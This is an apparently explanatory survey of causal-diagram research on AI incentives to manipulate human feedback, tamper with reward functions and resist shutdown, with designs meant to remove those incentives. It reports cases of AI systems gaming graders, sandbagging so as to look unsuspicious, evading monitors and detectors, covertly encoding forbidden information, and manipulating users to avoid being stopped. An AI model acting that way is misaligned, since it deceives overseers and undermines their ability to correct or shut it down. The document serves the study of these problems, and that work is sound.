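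The answers that changed people's judgment of themselves also earned higher ratings, so training on such ratings would reward the influence. But the researchers chose which model flattered people and did not train it on the participants' ratings. The experiments also don't show whether people gave higher ratings because their view of the conflict had changed or because they liked being agreed with. In a diagram, the first explanation is a path from the answer to the rating through the user's judgment, and the second is a path that bypasses that judgment.

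*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from ordinary use. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe form, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

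The team then tested a preference model, which predicts human ratings to provide a training signal. Although this model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for harm. The study of real conversations is observational, so it cannot show that the AI's influence caused the high ratings. Users often asked for the verdicts and scripts, and may have been pleased to get them.

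### Advice uses the same arrows

A route that an audit finds from the AI to the human's choice is not necessarily a fault, because a good adviser also changes what people know, and sometimes what they want. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of an algorithm that tells a loan manager how likely an applicant is to repay. The manager treats high probabilities as lower than they are. Suppose the true probability is 0.8. If the algorithm reports 0.8, the manager acts as though it were 0.67, but if the algorithm reports 0.94, the manager acts on the correct value.

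Both reports have the same graph:

applicant → report → manager's decision → profit.

The honest report leads to a worse decision than the false one. The diagram's arrows don't show which report is true or which one the manager would want.

In Ward's informal account, an incentive to influence someone's choice counts as manipulation if it lowers that person's utility and as cooperation if it raises it. By this standard, the inflated 0.94 is cooperation if the manager wants to make accurate decisions. But Xu and Dean consider a manager who favors applicants of their own race, and an algorithm that lowers those applicants' scores to compensate. If the manager wants to favor them, the same technique counts as manipulation, even though it makes the decisions fairer.

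Sharma and colleagues use a different standard, under which an interaction disempowers a person if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Changing someone's behavior is not enough to count as disempowerment. The false 0.94 gives the manager a less accurate belief about what the algorithm estimated, even if the loan decision improves.

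Experiments can also measure the AI's methods separately from their effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, finance or health with an AI. The study measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how much participants' beliefs and behavior changed. A model could score high on one measure and low on the other, but a diagram with a single arrow from the AI's answer to the person's choice would not show which.

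## Keeping an AI from tampering with human feedback

If a person's feedback trains an AI's reward function, the AI can change what earns it reward later by influencing that feedback. Everitt and colleagues use the rocks-and-diamonds game to compare designs that remove the incentive to do this.

### The path through the reward function

Their diagram has a chance node for the intended reward function, Θ*, and one for the implemented function at each step (Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on). Each reward depends on the current state and the current implemented function. The next implemented function depends on the previous one, the state, the AI's action and Θ*, because the user corrects the function toward what they want. Two paths lead from the AI's first action to its next reward:

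A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

The designers want the AI to earn reward through the first path, by changing the world. The second path runs through the reward function, so the AI may also have an instrumental control incentive on Θ₂.

In the game, the implemented function consists of two weights:

R = w_D × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_R × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants w_D = 1 and w_R = −1, but as before, the function starts with these values swapped and stays that way until the AI visits the user. Each weight also has its own square, and stepping on it flips that weight between −1 and 1. The designers count stepping on a weight's square or walking around the user as tampering.

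Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, with room for all of them in the goal area. Once the objects are in place, each plan earns the following reward per step:

| Plan | By the function in force at the time | By the function in force at the start | By the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the user correct the weights, then bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
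| Flip the diamond weight and bring everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

A standard RL agent maximizes the first column of numbers, so it sets both weights to 1 and collects everything. Its diagram isn't missing any arrow whose absence would prevent this.

### Scoring the future with the current function

In current-reward-function optimization, the AI scores every future state with its current reward function, as an observation-utility agent does. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. In the diagram of the AI's first decision, Θ₁ determines all the rewards, and the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ is gone. Flipping the diamond weight no longer helps the AI, because it judges the result by the middle column, where bringing everything scores only 1.

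But the AI will still obey Θ₂ at the next step. It might bring rocks to the goal area for a while and then remove them after a correction. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and distinguish two ways of planning for it.

A "TI-considering" agent foresees that its later self will follow the new function. Its diagram keeps the path

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

which gives it a reason to preserve the function it has. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current function would guide all its later moves. Its planning diagram also lacks the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, so no path leads through Θ₂ to the rewards.

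Suppose the direct route to the rocks crosses the user's square and leaves ten steps with the objects in place, while a detour leaves eight. Under the initial function, the detour is worth 2 × 8 = 16. The TI-considering agent expects −1 × 10 = −10 from the direct route, because the user would correct it and it would then bring the diamond instead. It therefore takes the detour. The TI-ignoring agent expects 2 × 10 = 20 from the direct route, so it goes that way and the user corrects it.

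The TI-ignoring agent does not look for the user either. If the shortest way to the rocks does not cross the user's square, it keeps collecting rocks until someone intervenes. It also does nothing to keep a future correction useful. For example, it might push the diamond into a corner, where the agent could not retrieve it, whatever function it was given later.

The better version depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The learning algorithm may favor one of them. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the agent will then take the actions it rates highest, may naturally ignore the inconsistency. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take it into account.

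### Three assumptions about missing arrows

These results depend on what else the reward function can affect or reveal:

| Assumption | What the diagram leaves out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private | An arrow from the implemented function to later states | The AI changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate |
| State-based | An arrow from a later function to the rewards given by the current one | The current function gives a bonus for having a certain function later |
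| Uninformative | A common cause of the function's updates and the way the world works | The AI provokes a correction because the user's reaction reveals something useful |

The TI-considering agent needs all three assumptions to ensure that its only motive is to preserve its function. The TI-ignoring agent needs only the first two to have no motive to influence the function at all. It cannot gain from the information in a later function because it plans as if it will not see that function.

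All the designs also assume that some working reward function exists at every step. If the AI's actions could make the program crash, the diagram would need another possible outcome.

### Treating feedback as evidence

A direct learner, like the robot in an assistance game, tries to maximize the intended reward function, Θ*, and treats feedback as evidence about it. Its diagram replaces the implemented reward functions with nodes for the user's feedback (D₁, D₂ and so on). Arrows run from Θ* to the feedback and to every reward, but no arrow runs from the feedback to a reward, and nothing the AI does affects Θ*.

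The AI can still influence the feedback, but this affects its reward only through its own later actions:

A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The second graphical test shows that the AI's only motive for influencing the feedback is to make it more informative. This requires the feedback to meet the same three assumptions. It must not affect the state directly, the intended reward must not depend on it, and it must carry no information about how the world works. The AI can then learn only about Θ* from the feedback.

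In the game, a direct learner that trusts the user's corrections visits the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. How much it trusts them matters. Suppose it starts out 70% sure that the user wants rocks, and that collecting the right objects is worth 1 and the wrong ones −1. Without asking, it collects rocks and expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the user's answers are always right, asking raises this to 1. If the AI thinks they are right only 60% of the time, an answer of "diamonds" raises its probability that the user wants diamonds to

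0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39.

It would still collect rocks, so it has no reason to visit the user. The designer has to supply the assumed reliability because the AI never observes Θ* or its true rewards. A wrong assumption can make the AI ignore a correct user.

The motive to get more informative feedback can also be dangerous. If the user's voluntary answers are right 80% of the time, following them gives an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An interrogation that always extracted the truth would raise this to 1. A reward that counts only rocks and diamonds doesn't penalize the interrogation, so the AI gains 0.4 by forcing the user to answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It also affects counterfactual reward functions, which are based on what the feedback would have been if the AI had followed a safe policy.

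The designers can combine direct learning with the TI-ignoring design. The AI then plans as if its current method of learning from feedback will never change, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that method. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch the AI to a fixed reward function.

### What a square for the user would change

None of these diagrams includes the user as a decision-maker. In the first diagram, the user's corrections are part of the rule that updates the implemented function. In the direct learner's diagram, the feedback is a chance node. Both leave out strategic feedback, which a person chooses for its effect on the AI.

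Suppose a user values a rock at −0.2, and the AI starts with an estimate of 0.6. The AI averages its estimate with the number the user gives. An honest answer of −0.2 produces an estimate of 0.2, and the AI brings rocks that the user doesn't want. If the user exaggerates and says −1, the estimate becomes −0.2, which is correct. A human decision node, with a utility node for the user, would predict this exaggeration, just as it predicted teaching in the paperclip game.

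A square also makes it easier to see when the privacy assumption fails. A user who can correct the reward function may also inspect it and decide to switch the AI off. The function then affects later states through the user's choice:

Θ₂ → user's choice → S₃.

Even a TI-ignoring agent may then have a reason to make the function look acceptable.

Everitt and colleagues' results don't carry over directly when the user's feedback is modeled as a decision node, because a strategic user changes their feedback rule when the AI's policy changes. Using a decision node also doesn't prevent interrogation unless the AI's utility includes the harm to the user.

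### Asking about an action the AI didn't take

Decoupled approval is meant to keep training from reinforcing the corruption of feedback, even when the AI can corrupt it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a supervisor scores actions by their long-term desirability, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

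The agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training updates the policy using only that score.

Suppose working deserves an approval score of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. If the agent asked about the action it took, pressing would score 10 and working 1. With decoupling, an agent that presses the button half the time gets an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about pressing. Working averages 1 more than pressing however often the agent presses the button.

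For policy-gradient training, which raises the probability of actions that score well, the same reasoning gives

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

Here k is the action the agent asks about, δ(k) is its true approval, c is the corruption, and ∇log π(k) is the change to the policy that makes k more likely. The corruption can be averaged separately because it depends on the action taken, which the agent samples independently of k. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The corruption therefore has no effect on training on average.

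The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every score. Flattery that makes a person rate everything 0.2 higher fits this assumption, but persuading the person that flattery is good does not, because that raises only flattery's score. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. The supervisor also has to judge actions whose results they never see.

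The experiments, which predate today's language-model agents, took place in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
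| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with feedback the agent could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows show results for policy-gradient training. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiments did not test whether people could give equally good scores.

The detector had reliably caught tampering by an earlier agent. When the researchers used it as a penalty during training, a new agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

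### Approving each step in advance

Even without decoupling, the approval-trained agents in the apple game tampered much less than the standard ones. They moved the blocks when they came across them but did not seek them out. Their training rewarded only the current step, so they had no reason to create opportunities for later tampering.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the same principle for longer tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training reinforces each action according to its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

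value of action a in state s = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Ordinary RL trains an action on the rewards that actually follow it. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's approval of the action, so the foresight comes from the overseer, much as in Christiano's approval-directed agents. In the causal influence diagram for each action, no path from the action to the utility that trains it passes through later states or rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has no control incentive on those later variables. It may still have a control incentive on the current approval, which would give it a reason to mislead the overseer.

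They compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings:

- In a programming task, a language model first wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary RL led it to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code according to separate tests.
- In a loan task, a model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the applicant. By design, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
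- In a game called Camera Dropbox, an agent had to push one block into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw it fall. The ordinary agent blocked the camera so that it could push in two blocks and earn twice the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The overseer has to base approval on a prediction, not on what happens afterwards. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The summarizing model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality because this improved the score.

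Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested how much MONA's results depend on the quality of the approval. In the original study's released data from training neural networks on this game, agents trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time, and those trained with MONA and perfect approval never did. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned predictor. The best resulting agent did not cheat either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's trials used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

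MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, whose failures they expect developers can detect and fix. MONA does not address cheating within a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear.

One proposed remedy is a helper AI that points out errors and manipulation to the person giving feedback. Ward and colleagues observe that this does not remove the path from the AI's behavior through the person's judgment to the reward. The AI also gains a reason to deceive the helper, and the two AIs might cooperate to manipulate the person.

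### Evidence from current models

Everitt and colleagues' designs specify the function an AI uses to judge its plans. Developers of language models have less direct control, because a model may learn to follow the intended reward, the implemented one or something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run without safety training.

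The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
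|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, like the standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds game. The experiment shows a possible motive for tampering, but the model did not change the grader or its feedback. The result does not show how the released o3 behaves.

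*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a more direct influence on feedback. In RLHF, raters usually compare answers from the model being trained, so the model helps determine the reward function learned from their choices. The researchers trained a model to produce some good answers that mentioned "AI" and some poor ones that did not. The raters (mostly another language model) preferred the good answers. In 41% of comparisons, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human raters showed a similar pattern.

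The reward model then learned to favor the word as well as the quality. After further training, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. The raters had no liking for the word itself: when two answers were otherwise similar, the AI rater usually preferred the one without it. In the diagram, the path runs

model's answers → comparisons → reward function → later reward,

and the model can use it without deceiving anyone about the quality of its answers. The experiment shows that this kind of tampering can work, but not that models learn it on their own. The bias did not grow when the researchers made the answers with and without the word similar in quality.

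Other evidence concerns agents tampering with what an automated reward function observes. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from changing the function itself, and give the example of an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play simple games with a visible reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In a game about watering tomatoes, where the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41. When the researchers trained smaller models on some of the games, the gap between reward and hidden score grew.

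The prompts did not state the goal, so the models may have failed some tests because they misunderstood the task. Misunderstanding can also produce apparent successes. In a game about accepting interruption, one model got a high safety score because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect.

Reports on frontier models describe similar behavior with real graders. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a program look faster by moving work outside the part that a grader timed. In another task, it found the grader's test data and trained a forecasting model on it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

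Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, writes that the model showed unstated awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. In those environments, 6% of episodes were actively exploitative. These cases mostly involve automated graders, so they are weaker evidence of how often models manipulate human feedback.

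*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. But models may cheat less in tests partly because they recognize that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) presents a tentative study of a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

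## Removing influence on the human's choice from the AI's objective

An AI's objective can leave out a causal path that exists in the world. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, the TI-ignoring agent can change its future reward function, but it plans as if this would make no difference. Designers can treat a person's request the same way, so that the AI can still influence the request but is not rewarded for the results. Much of the work on this idea is about shutdown requests.

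### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a diagram in which one AI makes two decisions, with the human's request in between. The diagram must contain the path

D₁ → … → H → … → D₂ → … → S → … → U.

The AI makes its first decision, D₁, before the human's request, H, which is 0 for "stop" and 1 for "continue". D₂ is the AI's response. S is 0 if the AI and any other systems it has created have shut down, and U is the human's utility.

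D₂ and S are separate nodes because an AI may try to shut down and fail, for example if it has already made copies of itself that don't obey. A human may also pull the plug, in which case the shutdown request takes effect whatever the AI decides.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot whose training maximizes the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation (L = 1) and half do not (L = 0). The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). Manipulation reverses the user's request:

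H = L if M = 0, and H = 1 − L if M = 1.

The chatbot then decides whether to stay on, so S is simply its second decision. The user's utility is

U = S × (2L − 1).

A continued conversation is therefore worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to a user who doesn't, and ending it is worth 0. If the chatbot obeys users without manipulating them, it keeps talking only to those who value the conversation, and the average utility is 0.5. If it manipulates them and obeys the resulting requests, it keeps talking only to those who would rather stop, and the average is −0.5. Training for talking time favors neither policy, because the chatbot talks longest if it ignores the requests and never shuts down.

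### Paying the AI for being stopped

The designers could give the chatbot a normal reward function, R^N, that applies after "continue" and a shutdown reward function, R^S, that applies after "stop". Suppose R^N = S and R^S = −2S, so staying on earns 1 after "continue" and loses 2 after "stop". The chatbot then gets the most reward by obeying.

The AI gets more reward after "continue" than after "stop", which can give it a reason to influence the request. If half of users value the conversation and half don't, manipulation gains nothing, because it reverses as many requests in one direction as in the other. If only 30% valued it, manipulating everyone would raise the share of "continue" requests from 30% to 70%, and the average reward from 0.3 to 0.7.

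Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, removes this motive by compensating the AI for a stop request. Its objective is the expected value of

H × R^N + (1 − H) × (R^S + f),

where the compensation is

f = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0].

The designers calculate f separately for each first decision, assuming that the AI then responds to the request in the best way. For the chatbot, f is 1 − 0 = 1. The expected value of its objective is now 1 after either request, even if only 30% of users value the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing from manipulation.

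The same thing happens in general. With f filled in, the AI's expected score is

P(H = 1) × E[R^N | H = 1] + P(H = 0) × (E[R^S | H = 0] + f) = E[R^N | H = 1].

The probability of a stop request no longer appears in the AI's objective. When the AI makes its first decision, it plans as if it will never receive one.

This can lead the AI to create systems that nobody can stop. Suppose the chatbot could launch a helper that adds 0.2 to R^N but can't be shut down. After a stop request, the helper would keep running and R^S would be −2, but the compensation would rise from 1 to 1.2 + 2 = 3.2, which covers the whole loss. The chatbot expects 1.2 with the helper and 1 without it, so it launches the helper. For the same reason, as Carey and Everitt point out, such an AI has no motive to maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down.

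A second loophole comes from the difference between observing a request and intervening on it. Suppose half of all conversations would be long, worth 1, and half would be short, worth 0.2, whatever the chatbot does. If requests are independent of length, E[R^N | H = 1] is 0.6. But if the chatbot irritates users in the short conversations until they ask to stop, while everyone else continues, only long conversations have H = 1. The chatbot's score then rises to 1, although it hasn't made any conversation longer.

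### Intervening on the request

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the observed requests with interventions:

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

The AI looks for a policy that does well in two imagined cases, where something outside its control sets the request to "continue" in one and "stop" in the other. Designers can weight the two cases differently, but the AI's actions can't change those weights.

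Irritating users in short conversations no longer helps, because every conversation continues under do(H = 1) and the average is 0.6 either way. The AI also has to prepare for being stopped. Launching the helper would score 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, compared with 1 + 0 = 1 for a chatbot that can shut down completely.

Here are the scores of five policies in the original example, with equal numbers of both kinds of user:

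| Chatbot's policy | Talking time | Utility indifference | Causal indifference | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone and obey | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Never shut down | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods make obedience the best response to a request. But they give the same score to the first two policies, which differ by one point for the user, so the chatbot has no incentive either to manipulate people or to avoid manipulating them.

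When manipulation and honesty score equally, a small side benefit can make the AI prefer manipulation. If manipulative replies took longer to read and added 0.1 to R^N, manipulation would score higher under both methods, by 1.1 to 1. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case in which both methods lead the AI to manipulate its overseer. The AI also has no reason to warn anyone that it is about to do harm if the warning's only effect would be to change the request.

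Carey and Everitt prove that indifference makes shutdown safe under certain conditions. The most important condition is that an AI indifferent to a shutdown request must still leave the human able to tell when to stop it. The situation has to ensure this, because neither formula rewards the AI for doing it.

### Choosing which effects count

A request is one of many things that designers might not want an AI to use as a means to an end. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A user's political beliefs are an example. A reward for moving users toward the "right" beliefs could be worse than no reward, so designers would rather remove the AI's motive to influence those beliefs.

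A path-specific objective does this by giving the AI credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part, Z. The score of an action a is, up to a constant,

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where ā is a default action and Z_ā is what Z would have been if the AI had taken it. The rest of the world responds to a as usual. Causal indifference is a special case in which Z is the human's request.

In one example, an AI gets a reward of 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for taking a short path and reaching it before it melts. A person standing next to a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river to get the 10. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, with staying on the path as the default, the AI plans as if pushing would leave the person where they were. Under that assumption the short path stays blocked, so the AI takes the long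 one.

The AI doesn't try to keep the delicate part unchanged, and it still reacts to changes. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the AI takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the AI a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, its average reward would have been 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary AI. A penalty alone would prevent deliberate pushing in this simple case, but the method is for cases where nobody knows how to write one.

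Designers can fill in Z_ā by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z usually changes, or holding Z at its present value. Current-reward-function optimization takes the third approach, with the reward function as Z. MONA goes further and cuts the paths through all later states and rewards.

Experiments alone generally can't measure these effects over more than one time step. The formula combines the results of one action with the delicate state that would have followed another, and nobody can observe both in the same episode, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

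Removing an AI's motive to influence a person's choice also doesn't stop it from influencing that choice. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world "stable" if influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. They tested a case that was not stable, using a simulated service that recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown, and ordinary training favored systems that made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed the change in tastes but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Tastes drifted somewhat even when the service chose articles at random.

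### What the person would have said

Indifference methods take the request out of the AI's influence by imagining that something else sets it. Counterfactual reward functions instead use the feedback that the person would have given if the AI had followed a fixed safe policy, π_safe. Everitt and colleagues write the reward at each step as a function of the real state and this hypothetical reward function, so the AI maximizes

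E[Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)].

Here Θ̃ₜ is the reward function that would have been in force at step t under π_safe.

They draw this as a twin-network diagram, which contains two copies of most nodes. One copy shows what happens under the AI's real policy and the other what would have happened under π_safe. Facts that the AI cannot affect appear once, with arrows into both copies. For the chatbot, with "leave the user alone" as the safe policy, the diagram contains these paths:

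- M → H → chatbot's response → S → reward
- L → H
- L → H̃ → reward

H̃ is the request the user would have made without manipulation, so it always equals L. No arrow runs from M to H̃. If H̃ decides which of the chatbot's two reward functions applies, the objective is

E[H̃ × R^N + (1 − H̃) × R^S].

Leaving users alone and obeying them scores 0.5. Manipulating them and obeying them scores −1, because the chatbot then stays on only with users who would have asked it to stop, and it loses 2 for each of them. Under indifference, the two policies scored the same.

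The AI still uses the real request as evidence. Every path from H to the reward passes through the chatbot's response, so by the second graphical test, the only reason the chatbot could have to influence H is to make H more informative about H̃. To use this evidence, the AI must predict what people would do under the safe policy. It can learn this from data if people's feedback depends on events in the same way in both copies. A direct learner, in contrast, needs its designers to specify how reliable the feedback is.

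The drawback is that the AI can ignore corrections that its actual behavior made necessary. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the user tells it to stop. Under the safe policy, it would have given no advice and the user would have wanted to continue. H̃ is therefore 1, so staying on scores 1 and stopping scores 0. The chatbot stays on, even though the user has good reason to stop it.

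### Learning that the AI cannot steer

Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions are both ways to make a learning process "uninfluenceable", a term from a 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues. As Everitt and colleagues explain it, the expected output of the process must be the same whatever the AI does:

E[learned reward function | π] = E[learned reward function | π′]

for any two policies π and π′. The sandwich drone fails this test if it sends the user home, but passes if it only finds out where the user already is.

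An average over all users can hide manipulation, though. The proportion of the chatbot's users who ask to continue is one half with or without manipulation, so the average request stays the same even when every request is wrong. The designers need the equality to hold separately for users who value the conversation and users who don't, which it does for H̃ but not for H.

An uninfluenceable learner may still have a reason to interrogate people. Its advantage over a TI-ignoring agent is that it knows its estimate of the reward function may change, so it can prepare for several possibilities. This may make it more careful about side effects.

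### Planning in a world that differs from the real one

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) draws two diagrams for each AI. The "learning world" is where the AI acts and collects data. The "planning world" is a model that the AI builds from those data, with deliberate changes by the designers. The AI finds the best action in the planning world and then takes it in the learning world.

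For an AI with a stop button, the button works in the learning world, but the designers leave its effect out of the planning world. The AI may predict that someone will press it, but it plans as if it would keep acting afterwards, so it has no direct reason to prevent the press. Holtman adds two automatic stops in the same way. One shuts the AI down after a fixed time, and the other shuts it down if its expected utility becomes suspiciously high, which may mean that it has gained too much power.

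A second design lets people type a new reward function into a terminal. Suppose the current function rewards the AI for paperclips. If the AI planned using an accurate model of the terminal, it would type in a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step, and would fight anyone in its way even for a 1% chance of success. Holtman removes this motive in the same way as current-reward-function optimization, by using the current function to score every future step in the planning world.

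Holtman also gives a precise test for indifference. The AI is indifferent to a node if replacing the node's rule in the planning world with any other rule would leave the AI's expected utility unchanged. If the AI can affect a node but the usual path test rules out a control incentive on it, the AI is indifferent to that node.

In the terminal design, the test applies to the signal from the terminal but not to the terminal itself, whose metal an AI could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the AI a nearby supply of scrap metal that is easier to get.

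The stop button has a similar problem. An AI might plan to threaten people into helping it make paperclips. The people in its planning world behave like real people, who are less likely to give in while they can reach a stop button. The AI therefore has a reason to block the button, even though pressing it would not affect the AI in the planning world. In simulations of an earlier version of the terminal design, the people in the planning world attacked the AI because their terminal didn't work, a reason that real people with a working terminal would not have had.

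The same approach works for a system that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it:

E[accuracy of the answer | do(nobody reads it)].

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of survival leaves this chance unchanged, but a forecast of failure makes customers withdraw their money, which raises the chance of failure to 95%. An oracle that maximizes its actual accuracy predicts failure, because it will be right 95% of the time instead of 90%. A counterfactual oracle maximizes the accuracy its forecast would have if nobody read it, so it predicts survival, which would be right 90% of the time rather than 10%. Developers could train such a system by hiding some of its forecasts and scoring only those. Its users would have to remember that its forecasts leave out the effects of people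 reading them.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

All these methods control what the AI has an incentive to do. Carey and Everitt also give three conditions that an AI's behavior must meet for a human to be safe with it, whatever the AI's incentives.

An AI is obedient if a stop request always makes it shut down:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Carey (2024) argues in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that human control presumably means that the human's instructions have some causal effect on what the AI does. An AI that shuts down at the right moments for reasons unrelated to those instructions does not meet that standard.

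The human is vigilant if they ask the AI to stop whenever, given what they can see, they would be better off without it:

if E[U | what the human sees] < E[U_(S=0) | what the human sees], then H = 0.

U_(S=0) is the utility the human would get if the AI shut down. Vigilance depends on the AI as well as the human, because the AI can mislead the human or leave out what they need to know. A vigilant human may ask for a shutdown more often than necessary.

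The third condition, caution, says that shutting the AI down must not leave the human worse off than a neutral level of utility, set at 0:

E[U_(S=0)] ≥ 0.

If influence on the human's choice isn't removed from the AI's objective, the AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a chatbot has taken over a user's prescriptions, so that the user's utility is −2 if the chatbot stays on and −5 if it is shut down. A vigilant user leaves it on. The chatbot hasn't disobeyed anyone, but the user still ends up with a utility of −2.

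Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whatever the human sees, either they ask the AI to stop and it does, or continuing is at least as good for them as stopping. Their expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be after a shutdown, which the caution condition requires to be at least 0. The conditions still permit some manipulation if it comes with enough benefit. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

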